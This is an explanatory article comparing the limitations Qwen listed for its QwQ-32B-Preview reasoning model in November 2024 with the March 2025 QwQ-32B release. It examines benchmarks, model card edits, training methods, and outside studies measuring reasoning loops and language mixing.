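# Qwen's QwQ-32B reasoning model: the two release posts and their stated limitations

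## The November 2024 preview and the four limitations it listed

QwQ-32B-Preview is a language model that Alibaba's Qwen team released on 27 November 2024 as an early experiment in machine reasoning. The announcement post, "QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown", listed four limitations: the model could mix languages, it could reason in circles, it needed stronger safety measures, and it was weaker outside mathematics and coding. In March 2025 the team released a finished model, QwQ-32B. In that release post, the team did not list limitations or say whether the four problems had been fixed, so finding out requires other people's measurements.

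Qwen is a family of language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's cloud computing unit introduced the first of them in August 2023, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*. By December 2024, other developers had made more than 78,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, according to Liu's *Alibaba Cloud unveils new research model for enhanced visual reasoning*. A flaw in a Qwen model can therefore appear in products that do not carry the Qwen name.

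### What a reasoning model does

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model is trained to first write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which it can try, check and abandon approaches before committing to an answer.

OpenAI set the pattern for reasoning models like QwQ with o1, which it introduced on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's attempts and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each question. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average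 and o1 solved 74%, which gave other developers a reason to copy the approach.

Qwen let users read the preview's reasoning trace, so they could see it switch languages or repeat earlier reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a model-written summary instead.

Two people could run the preview on the same question and get different impressions of how often it gets stuck, depending on the temperature they use. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature determines how much chance enters the choice among them. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so there is no randomness to break a repetition once it starts. For the later QwQ-32B, Qwen recommended a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding, in a passage that a user quoted in Hugging Face's *recommended generation parameters*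 thread. Qwen gave no such advice in the preview's model card, the page it published to describe the model and its use.

### The model and its release post

According to Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the model has 32.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to determine its behaviour. The context length is 32,768 tokens, which is the limit for the question, reasoning trace and answer combined. The licence is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

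The preview is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Qwen placed it on Hugging Face as seventeen files totalling about 65 gigabytes. OODA Loop's *Alibaba releases an 'open' challenger to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model* described the preview as the first rival to o1 that people could download under a permissive licence. However, The Decoder noted that Alibaba had released too few of the components for anyone to reproduce the model, and ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted that no research paper came with it. Outsiders could observe what the preview did but had little means of tracing a fault back to the training that caused it.

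No provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models, has served the preview since 23 October 2025, according to OpenRouter's *QwQ 32B Preview*. Because the model's weights are open, anyone with a copy of the files can still run and test it.

The November release post is unusual in listing the model's limitations before any benchmark result. Qwen expanded the name QwQ as "Qwen with Questions" and introduced the model as an eternal student of wisdom, aware that it knows nothing, whose thoughts "sometimes wander" and whose answers "aren't always complete". This description is a fairly accurate preview of the limitations, which are listed directly after it. OpenAI had opened its o1 post with percentiles and rankings. Qwen returned to the usual order in December 2024, when its card for *QVQ-72B-Preview*, a related model for images, gave the scores before the limitations.

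Qwen reported four good scores. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, though Qwen's post describes them, evidently by mistake, as "grade school level". MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. OpenAI's post gives figures for three of the same or closely related tests.

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
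| GPQA | 65.2% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| AIME | 50.0% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH-500 (OpenAI: MATH) | 90.6% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | not given | not given |

Each company tested its own model. OpenAI's numbers are for a single attempt per question, on the 2024 AIME and the "Diamond" subset of GPQA. Qwen's text does not specify the year, the subset or the number of attempts, so a gap of five points in either direction is weak evidence that one model is better. The scores do show that in late 2024 a freely downloadable model performed in the range of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had begun selling two months before. They have almost no bearing on the four limitations. Three of the tests cover mathematics or code, which Qwen described as strengths, and the fourth covers science. None measures common sense or the finer points of language, where Qwen said the model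 was weak.

### The four limitations

Qwen warned under the heading "Language Mixing and Code-Switching" that the model may mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly, making its responses less clear. A Chinese phrase could appear in the middle of an English trace, or a whole reply could be in the wrong language. The card's metadata lists only English, so users who relied on it would not expect this.

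Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described running into the problem on the day of release, after giving the model three English prompts. The model counted the letter "r" in "strawberry" correctly, at length, and wrote some decent-looking Python. But when Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle in the SVG graphics format, it replied in Simplified Chinese. Willison thought the drawing itself was pretty good.

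The trial shows that the behaviour was real and easy to run into, but three prompts are far too few to estimate its rate. Willison was also running a 20-gigabyte copy, less than a third of the size of Qwen's own files, and compressing a model that much can change how it behaves. The switch to Chinese made the text less clear to a reader who does not know the language, but the model still completed the task. Qwen did not indicate whether changing languages ever makes the final answer worse, which languages were involved, or whether the switching happened mainly in the trace or in the answer.

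Qwen uses the term "Recursive Reasoning Loops" for cases where the model reasons in circles, "leading to lengthy responses without a conclusive answer". A user would see the model return to an attempt it had abandoned, perhaps in nearly the same words, until the output reached its length limit. The model repeats some attempts even on the arithmetic puzzle that Qwen chose as its demonstration, though it solves the puzzle.

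Length alone is not a loop. Willison's pelican took 227 seconds of constant output and still ended in a drawing. To count loops, a tester would need a rule for when persistence becomes repetition, and Qwen supplied none. It did not name the kinds of problem that set loops off or the temperature at which it had seen them. The sample code in the model card adds a complication of its own, because it stops the output after 512 tokens, one sixty-fourth of the context length. That may do for the question in the sample, which is the strawberry one again. On a hard problem the same code could cut off a perfectly healthy trace long before its conclusion, and the user would be left, just as in a loop, with a lot of reasoning and no answer. (In the card for the image model, the corresponding limit is 8,192 tokens.)

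The safety item is the vaguest of the four. Qwen wrote only that the model "requires enhanced safety measures to ensure reliable and secure performance" and that users should be careful when deploying it, without describing any unsafe behaviour. A company considering the preview for a customer-facing product could not tell from the English text what precautions to take, or whether to expect instructions for crime, prejudiced remarks, obedience to malicious prompts, or something else. This gap matters because the model is open-weight, so whoever deploys it has to supply the missing measures.

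The card's sample code does include one safety-related instruction, placed before the user's question, that describes the model as a "helpful and harmless" assistant. This may influence the replies, but any developer can delete it, and Qwen published no test of the model with or without it.

OpenAI's post is an example of fuller disclosure at the time. Its table of safety results shows that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of especially difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, with separate figures for harassment, sexual content and advice on violent or non-violent wrongdoing. These were OpenAI's own tests, and a company has an incentive to pick flattering ones. Still, the results can be compared with a later model's scores, which isn't possible with Qwen's sentence.

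The last limitation is "Performance and Benchmark Limitations". Qwen wrote that the model is very good at mathematics and coding. Elsewhere it "has room for improvement", and Qwen's two examples were common sense and "nuanced language understanding". Presumably a user would notice silly answers to everyday questions, or a missed implication in a piece of prose. Every model has room for improvement, however, and it is unclear whether Qwen meant that the preview was worse at these things than at mathematics, worse than competing models, or worse than Qwen's own ordinary models. The last would be the most useful to know, because it would mean that training for reasoning had made the model worse in these areas.

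OpenAI had reported a similar weakness in o1-preview, based on a comparison with GPT-4o. Human trainers read anonymous pairs of replies from the two models and voted for the better one. They favoured o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks. The closest equivalent for the Qwen preview is a score that an outside contributor proposed adding to its model card in December 2024. The proposed revision of Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* card gives the model 40.35% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about the form of its answer. That looks low, but the revision lists no other model's score for comparison, and instruction following is not one of the two skills that Qwen mentioned.

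### What Qwen cut from the list

The post and the model card list the same four limitations in identical wording. The card's edit history, in Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* (2024) repository, shows that the team went through four versions of the list on 27 November alone. Earlier that day, the list included some material that the published version leaves out.

Qwen described the limitations bluntly in the first version. It listed the loops under the heading "Endless Repetition" and explained the performance limitation by saying that the team had optimised the model only for reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics. In the much longer draft that replaced it, Qwen extended language mixing to cover inconsistent technical terms. It also warned that the model might produce inappropriate, biased or potentially harmful responses and might give way to adversarial prompts, which are written to get round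 its safeguards. Qwen also made excuses in this draft, such as attributing language mixing to the model's "broad knowledge base".

A third, shorter version kept the warnings about harmful content and adversarial prompts. Qwen deleted them in the final edit, which left the safety item without any details a tester could use. The same edit broadened two other admissions by removing "occasionally" from the item on language mixing and no longer limiting the loops to "complex logical problems". The history contains no reason why Qwen cut the warnings, and a wish for brevity would explain it as well as a wish to play the matter down. It also doesn't show whether the public could see the earlier drafts.

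Qwen still deserves credit for putting four faults at the top of its own announcement, at least one of which an ordinary user hit within hours. But the list can't serve as a baseline, because a model that "may" switch languages could do so in one reply out of two or one out of ten thousand. Qwen was more precise in the December card for its image model. It reused the four headings, with much the same text under the first three, but under the fourth it wrote that the model may lose track of the picture during long reasoning. It also wrote there that the model is not significantly better than the older Qwen2-VL-72B at recognising people, animals or plants, which anyone with both models could check.

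The final edit of 27 November also removed two promises. In the third version, Qwen had written that it was actively improving the safety mechanisms and working to raise performance on a wider range of benchmarks. The published list doesn't promise to fix any of the four limitations, so Qwen had no stated commitments on them to report on when it released the finished model in March.

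## The March 2025 release and what became of the list

Qwen released the finished model, QwQ-32B, in the first week of March 2025 with a post titled "QwQ-32B: Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning". Its main claim is that QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, performs comparably to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Qwen noted that DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The two models therefore differ much less in computation than in the memory they need, but memory largely determines who can run a model. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, listed compressed copies of 17.2 to 34.8 gigabytes, and a good home computer can hold the smaller ones.

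Alibaba (2025) named five tests in its press release. The scores below come from *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The last column gives the scores for o1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's o1.

| Test | What it covers | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | competition mathematics | 79.5% | 79.8% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 63.4% | 65.9% | 53.8% |
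| LiveBench | six areas, from mathematics to language | 73.1% | 71.6% | 59.1% |
| IFEval | obeying explicit instructions | 83.9% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| BFCL | calling software tools | 66.4% | 60.3% | 62.8% |

On these figures, "comparable" is a fair description. QwQ-32B is ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on three tests and behind on two, and the gap is more than three points only on BFCL. But small leads are weak evidence. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers Qwen's next family of models, lists QwQ-32B at 72.0% on LiveBench, reducing its lead there from 1.5 points to 0.4.

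### How Qwen trained the model

Qwen said it started from a cold-start checkpoint but did not explain the term. For DeepSeek-R1, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), a cold start meant fine-tuning the underlying model on thousands of long worked examples so that it could write a reasoning trace before reinforcement learning began. Qwen probably did something similar, since its model card lists supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) alongside reinforcement learning. *Compact Reasoning* says QwQ-32B skipped this step, which seems to conflict with both the model card and Qwen's mention of a cold start. Qwen did not describe the examples, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained mixed languages or repetition for the model to copy.

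The first stage of reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and coding. An automatic checker tested whether the model's final answer to each mathematics problem was correct, and a server ran the model's code for each coding problem against prepared tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify success without anyone judging the quality of the answer. Qwen reported that performance in both subjects kept rising as training went on.

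Because the reward depends on the final answer, the model can write almost anything before it. A trace that begins in English, drifts into Chinese and ends with the right number gets the same reward as one written entirely in English. This stage should have discouraged the worst loops, at least on mathematics and code, because a trace that never reaches an answer gets no reward. But a model that tries the same failed approach six times before finding the right one still gets the full reward. The checks also don't reward declining a dangerous request or understanding a joke.

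DeepSeek tried to reduce language mixing during the equivalent stage for DeepSeek-R1 by adding a reward for language consistency, measured as the proportion of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language. Qwen's post describes no such reward. Qwen may have used one, but nothing in its account of the first stage would have reduced language mixing.

The second stage targeted general abilities. Some of the rewards came from rule-based checks, which can test, for example, whether a reply has the requested format. The rest came from a "general reward model", a separate model that scores replies to questions with no single correct answer. Qwen did not describe how it built this model, though for Qwen3 it trained one on data about which replies people preferred. According to Qwen, a small number of training steps improved instruction following, alignment with human preference and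 performance as an agent (using tools to carry out a task), without a significant drop in mathematics or coding. Qwen published no scores from before and after this stage.

Only the second stage could have directly rewarded keeping to one language, stopping a fruitless line of thought or refusing to help with a crime. Whether it did is unclear, because Qwen did not disclose which behaviours the reward model scored highly, or whether it scored the reasoning trace or only the final answer.

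### The list and the new model card

The March post has no limitations section. Qwen also dropped the list of limitations from the model card, but two of the four problems reappear in the card's advice on settings. The table compares Qwen's November documents with those for the final release, using the March card as it stood in August 2026.

| Limitation | November post and card | March post | March model card |
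|---|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | The model may switch languages unexpectedly | No mention | A high presence penalty may cause "occasional language mixing" |
| Reasoning loops | The model may reason in circles without reaching an answer | No mention | Users should avoid greedy decoding, to prevent "endless repetitions" |
| Safety | The model needs stronger safety measures, and users should be careful | No mention | No mention |
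| Weakness outside mathematics and coding | Common sense and nuanced language need improvement | Claimed gains in instruction following, human preference and agent tasks | A general claim of better performance, especially on hard problems |

If the model still repeats itself at the recommended temperature of 0.6, Qwen suggests raising the presence penalty, a setting that lowers the chance of every token already in the output. The suggested range is 0 to 2, where 0 has no effect. Qwen warns that higher values may cause some language mixing and slightly worse performance. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason for the mixing is that the penalty makes an English word less likely after the model has used it, while a Chinese word with the same meaning isn't penalized until the model uses that too.

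This advice is more useful than the November list because it gives users something to change, but it covers less. In November, Qwen warned that the model could mix languages whatever the settings, whereas the March card mentions language mixing only as a side effect of one setting. A reader could easily conclude that the model keeps to one language at the recommended settings, which Qwen never claimed. The term "endless repetitions" suggests identical text, but a model can also keep repeating the same reasoning in different words, and the card has no advice on that.

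Qwen did fix one problem with its sample code, by raising the output limit from 512 tokens to 32,768.

Two months after the release, Qwen was still screening QwQ-32B's output for both faults. To prepare training examples for Qwen3, the team had QwQ-32B write several responses to each problem. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team then removed responses with wrong answers, apparent guesses, substantial repetition or inappropriate language mixing. This suggests that Qwen did not consider either problem fully solved. The filtering is weak evidence of how common they were, though, since a careful team might apply such filters to any model's output and Qwen did not report how many responses it removed.

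Unlike the first post, the March 2025 post does not mention safety. Qwen also dropped the "helpful and harmless" instruction from the sample code, so developers who copy the new code no longer get it.

### Common sense and nuanced language

None of Alibaba's five tests is designed to measure common sense, and only LiveBench includes tasks on the finer points of language. AIME 24 and LiveCodeBench test math and coding, where the preview already excelled. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, such as writing more than 300 words. BFCL measures whether a model calls software tools correctly.

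*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) has six categories, one of which is language comprehension. In this category, a model has to sort words into groups that share a hidden connection, correct typing errors without changing anything else, and put the shuffled sentences of a film synopsis back in order. The last task requires a sense of which events plausibly follow others, and is the closest that any of the five tests comes to testing common sense.

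The overall LiveBench score is the average of the six categories, so it can hide a weakness in language. When White and colleagues tested o1-mini, it scored 72.3% on reasoning and 40.9% on language, for an overall score of 56.7%. The press release and Qwen's March post do not break down QwQ-32B's score by category.

Comparing the two models on the same test is a better way to judge the fourth limitation, but few such comparisons exist. Most of the figures below are Qwen's own. The preview's IFEval score is the one an outside contributor proposed adding to its model card. The two Polish results come from CodeSOTA's *QwQ-32B* and the site's page on the preview, which copy them from a public ranking of models on Polish-language tasks.

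| Test | Preview | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 50.0% | 79.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 40.35% | 83.9% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension, in Polish) | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| PPC (recognising paraphrases, in Polish) | 82.2% | 81.5% |

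The model improved greatly at mathematics and programming, where it was already strong, but its science score barely changed. The two Polish tests come closest to measuring "nuanced language understanding", and the final release scored very slightly worse on both. The differences are too small to count as a decline, but there is no sign of improvement. Polish results may not carry over to English or Chinese.

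Instruction following is the exception, with a score that more than doubled, rising by over 43 points. Some of that gain may come from differences in testing. A short output limit, for example, would badly hurt a reasoning model's score, and the proposed revision to the preview's card omits the test setup. Still, so large a gain is hard to attribute to test conditions alone, and it is consistent with Qwen's claim about the second training stage.

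The November list also left open whether training for reasoning had made the model worse than Qwen's ordinary models at other things. It appears not to have done so in the final release. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores for both QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model more than twice its size. QwQ-32B scored 89.5 against 81.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, and 82.4 against 61.8 on a creative writing test. The two were almost level on IFEval, at 83.9 and 84.1. Language models grade the answers on the first two tests, and White and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes and tend to favour longer answers. The report has no scores for the preview, so these results don't show how much changed between November and March.

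### Whether "human preference" includes safety

Qwen's claim that the second stage improved "alignment with human preference" could be read as a claim about safety. DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 had a similar aim, which covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. People who compare replies may also prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, and a reward model trained on their choices would then score such refusals higher.

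But Qwen's own usage suggests otherwise. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes preference alignment as improving "helpfulness, engagement, and style" to give the user a more natural and satisfying experience. Its alignment tests cover instruction following, general requests and writing, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests. The report came two months later and covers a different family of models, so it may not match exactly what the team meant in March. It is still the best available guide to the phrase, and it suggests Qwen was claiming that people would like the answers better. *Compact Reasoning* went further, saying that the second stage encouraged the model to align "its values" with human preferences, although Qwen's post doesn't mention values.

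### When the list disappeared

Qwen had stopped publishing the list before March. Its December 2024 post for the image model QVQ-72B-Preview included a version of the list, but its February 2025 announcement of QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on the larger Qwen2.5-Max, listed no limitations. QwQ-Max-Preview was also a preview, so a habit of listing limitations only for unfinished models can't fully explain the change.

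QwQ-Max-Preview wrote the February post, and Qwen published the model's reasoning trace with it. The trace lists what the team had asked the model to include: its strengths, future updates and the plan to release it openly. Limitations are not on the list, so the team probably did not ask for them, although Qwen did not publish the request itself.

### What users of the final release can find out

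People still use QwQ-32B. Its Hugging Face page, archived in August 2026, showed 153,419 downloads in the previous month, whereas Qwen's preview no longer has a provider on OpenRouter. The *QwQ 32B* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, marks the model as deprecated and recommends Qwen3 32B instead. It lists no public service that offers QwQ-32B, so many users presumably run the model themselves.

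Companies that redistribute the model add little about its risks. NVIDIA's *qwq-32b* card, in its model catalogue, has "Unknown" in every field for the training data, including how Qwen collected and labelled it. NVIDIA tells developers to make sure the model meets their industry's requirements and to deal with unforeseen misuse.

The similar names make it easy to attribute a fault to the wrong model. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, originally offered the preview as "qwq". Willison noticed in March that the name now referred to the final release and that the preview had been renamed "qwq:32b-preview". A complaint about "qwq" could therefore concern either model, depending on when the user downloaded it. Some unofficial websites also list the preview's four limitations under the name QwQ-32B, as though Qwen had repeated them in March.

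## Reasoning loops and language mixing, measured in both models

The preview's announcement includes an example of circular reasoning. Qwen demonstrated the model by asking it to correct the equation 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 479, whose left side equals 141, by adding one pair of parentheses. The model tries about twenty placements, a few of which break the rule by using more than one pair. It tries 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) three times, redoing the whole sum and getting 275 each time. A few attempts later it reaches the correct answer, 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9. The parentheses contain 29, so the expression equals 1 + 406 + 72, or 479.

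This trace repeats itself and then recovers, unlike the loops Qwen warned about. A reader could not tell at the third 275 whether the model would recover. A tester who counted every repeated step as a loop would record this correct answer as a failure.

The preview also repeated itself after it had the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked it for the sum of 2 and 3. It answered correctly within 39 tokens but went on to produce 13 solutions in 901 tokens, two of which converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. On three sets of mathematics problems, it averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 solutions per problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than four, so the problem was not unique to Qwen. This repetition wastes time and money, but the user still gets an answer. It was also worst on easy problems, whereas loops tend to be worst on hard ones.

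### Loops in the final release

Qwen's list gave no rule for identifying loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. They ran several models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, collecting 20 responses to each problem at each temperature, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. With greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in 37%. DeepSeek made the second model by distillation, training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. Both models have 32 billion parameters and descend from Qwen2.5-32B, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

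The 4% depends heavily on the rule for detecting loops. If ten occurrences of a 10-token sequence count as a loop, QwQ-32B's rate is 49%. The rate falls to 16% at 20 occurrences and 6% at 40. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the loosest rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a long algebraic expression that the model had good reason to repeat. The strict rule therefore looks sensible for word-for-word loops, but it would miss a model that kept rephrasing the same failed idea.

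Models trained on QwQ-32B's output can also be less stable than QwQ-32B itself. Among the OpenThinker3 models, which were trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter version looped in 10% of responses with greedy decoding, and the 1.5-billion version looped in 30%.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no loops when they ran QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME at a temperature of 0.6. This doesn't contradict the 4%. Judging by their percentages, they probably collected one response to each of the 30 problems, and a model that loops 4% of the time would produce 30 responses without a loop about 29% of the time. They also used a mild repetition penalty, which Pipis and colleagues did not.

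The results differ on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops. Some tasks require calculating hundreds of digits of a square root or a long division. Others are logic puzzles or planning problems, such as moving 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. The model is instructed not to skip any steps. A numerical loop is a repeating run of digits more than 500 tokens long, and a statement loop is a repeating sentence or group of sentences. The rates below are for a temperature of 0.6.

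| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 24.29% | 5.77% | 30.06% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% | 50.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.76% | 0.57% | 25.33% |

QwQ-32B has ten times as many statement loops as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, and these loops are much closer to what Qwen described in November. Qwen3-32B, from the next family, does only a little better than QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have almost the same rate of numerical loops, so reasoning training probably didn't cause those. QwQ-32B's total is only slightly worse than the ordinary model's.

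The numerical rates may also be too high. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which the detector could mistake for a loop. The task also needs more than 500 digits, although Duan and colleagues say that none does. It's unclear how many other tasks have these problems.

The final release nearly always finishes on less adversarial material. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave it logic puzzles in six languages at the temperature Qwen recommends. It produced a complete trace and a final answer in 98% to 100% of cases, whatever the language and difficulty.

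None of these studies gives a loop rate for the preview, so they can't show whether loops became rarer between November and March. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) came closest in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They ran both models with greedy decoding and watched for loops, but did not publish a count. When an answer reached the token limit, they doubled the limit until the model either finished or fell into a loop. The preview's longest answer was exactly 32,768 tokens on MATH-500, in both Chinese and English, and exactly 8,192 on one set of Chinese college entrance questions in English translation. Lengths that match a limit exactly suggest that Li and colleagues had to cut those answers off. The preview therefore probably got stuck in loops at least occasionally, even on problems it was good at.

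### Why a model gets stuck

Pipis and colleagues explain loops by considering a point where a model can either make progress or do something easy, such as restating the problem. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and do the easy thing 30% of the time. A model that had learned this perfectly would never do the easy thing under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option.

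If the model can't distinguish the right next step among five possible ones, it splits the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Going back is easy to recognise, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. Greedy decoding picks it, and the model returns to the same point with nearly the same probabilities, so it goes back again.

A higher temperature lets the model take other steps. At Qwen's recommended 0.6, the probability of going back in this example is about 42%, and the five forward steps share the other 58%. If the probabilities stayed fixed, the model would go back ten times in a row only about once in 6,400 tries, whereas under greedy decoding it would always do so. The right step still has a probability of only 12%, so when the model leaves the loop, it usually takes a wrong step.

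Pipis and colleagues saw this in a small model they trained to find paths through a diagram with five branches. With greedy decoding, it solved 5.48% of the puzzles, fewer than the 20% it would get by guessing. They then added some exploration of wrong branches to the training examples. At a temperature of 1, the resulting model solved about 72%, but its answers averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the examples perfectly. They therefore call temperature a stopgap when the underlying errors are large.

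Raising the temperature works much better when the errors are small. In another version of the puzzle, the branches in the training examples were chosen at random, so the model only had to try branches until it found the right one. Instead, it developed slight preferences and kept returning to the same branches. Greedy decoding solved 44% of these puzzles, and sampling at higher temperatures solved about 99%. The preview's three returns to 275 look similar, although Pipis and colleagues did not test that model.

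Real loops are harder to leave than they would be if the probabilities were fixed, because repetition makes further repetition more likely. Duan and colleagues attribute this to how models weight earlier text. In the two models they examined closely, neither of them QwQ-32B, most of the attention went to the beginning of the text and the latest tokens. Once the latest tokens are all repeats, they make another repeat more likely. The sentences also began to repeat in meaning before they repeated in wording.

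QwQ-32B looped less on LoopBench when its sampling was more random. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, the highest setting, reduced the share of tasks with loops from 46.00% to 20.12%, and statement loops fell from 7.86% to 2.12%.

### Stopping endless output

Duan and colleagues also tried interrupting loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. In a test on 50 numerical loops, QwQ-32B then ended its reasoning within about 4,000 tokens 60% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3-32B. The test did not measure whether the answers were right. A developer could add such an interruption without retraining the model, but would still need a hard limit for the other 40%.

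Chen and colleagues sampled several of the preview's responses to each problem, kept those with correct answers and trained the model further to prefer shorter versions with fewer redundant solutions. This cut its output on MATH-500 by 48.6% without lowering accuracy. The training addresses redundancy like the thirteen solutions to 2 + 3, but it may do less for true loops, because selecting for correct answers would have excluded any response that never reached one.

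### Language mixing in the two models

Language mixing is easier to judge, because Li and colleagues gave both models the same 500 MATH-500 problems, in Chinese and in English. They then used a program to find where each response changed language. The program ignored formulas, variable names and common mathematical abbreviations, which look English but are normal in Chinese mathematical writing.

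| Measure | Preview | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with mixing, Chinese prompts | 77.4% | 29.2% |
| Answers with mixing, English prompts | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Mean switches per problem, Chinese prompts | 7.22 | 6.20 |
| Mean tokens between switches, Chinese prompts | 217 | 586 |
| Tokens in the other language, Chinese prompts | 4.28% | 0.48% |

For Chinese prompts, the final release mixed languages in well under half as many answers as the preview, and the proportion of text in the other language fell by almost nine-tenths. It still mixed languages more often than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (8.8%) and about as often as DeepSeek-R1 (27.1%). Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have added a constraint on language.

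Both models mixed languages so rarely on English prompts that there was almost nothing to improve. The Chinese reply Willison got to an English request therefore looks like bad luck, or a result of using a compressed copy of the model or asking for a drawing instead of a proof.

The average number of switches per answer barely fell, even though far fewer answers contained any. This average apparently includes answers with no switches, since multiplying it by the number of tokens between switches gives roughly the average length of all answers. If so, an answer that mixed languages contained about 9 switches in the preview and 21 in the final release. But the final release's answers were also about twice as long. If mixed answers were of typical length, both models switched about six times per thousand tokens in those answers. The final release's switches were brief, however, with only about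 16 tokens per answer in the other language, compared with 68 for the preview.

The mixing figures probably come from a set of runs that Li and colleagues cut off at 4,096 tokens, because the average lengths match. The final release averaged 3,420 tokens, which suggests that many of its answers reached the cutoff. Any later language switches would be missing, so its true mixing rate may be higher than 29.2%. The improvement over the preview is probably still real, because the final release wrote twice as much text before the cutoff and mixed languages in far fewer answers.

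Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which the final release's model card advises against. They suspect that this setting explains why they found less mixing than DeepSeek had reported in an early version of R1. Mixing might therefore be more common at the recommended temperature.

### Why rewarding only the answer encourages mixing

In the preview's Chinese answers, many of the switches were single English words or phrases. The model would write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about division by zero, which takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two. It also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it switched languages completely when it was stuck, but this often didn't help.

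Training on human-written answers discourages mixing languages because people usually write, and prefer to read, one language at a time. Rewarding only the final answer, as Qwen did in the first training stage, removes that pressure and can favour mixing. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The model therefore learns to mix languages if its mixed-language attempts are right more often.

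Li and colleagues looked for this in successive versions of Tina-Open-RS1, a small model trained with this method. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 training steps. At step 800, mixed responses scored 0.681 on average and single-language responses 0.441. By step 1,200 the single-language responses scored slightly higher, but mixing kept increasing, so better scores can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the percentages, each version seems to have produced only 64 responses. The study of QwQ itself can't isolate the cause, because Qwen changed other parts of the training too.

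Whether mixing is a fault depends partly on whether it helps the model find the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking English words in the preview's responses to Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500, but on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, the Chinese-only responses did better than the unrestricted ones. Li and colleagues think the model reasoned better in Chinese on the Gaokao questions but switched to English out of habit.

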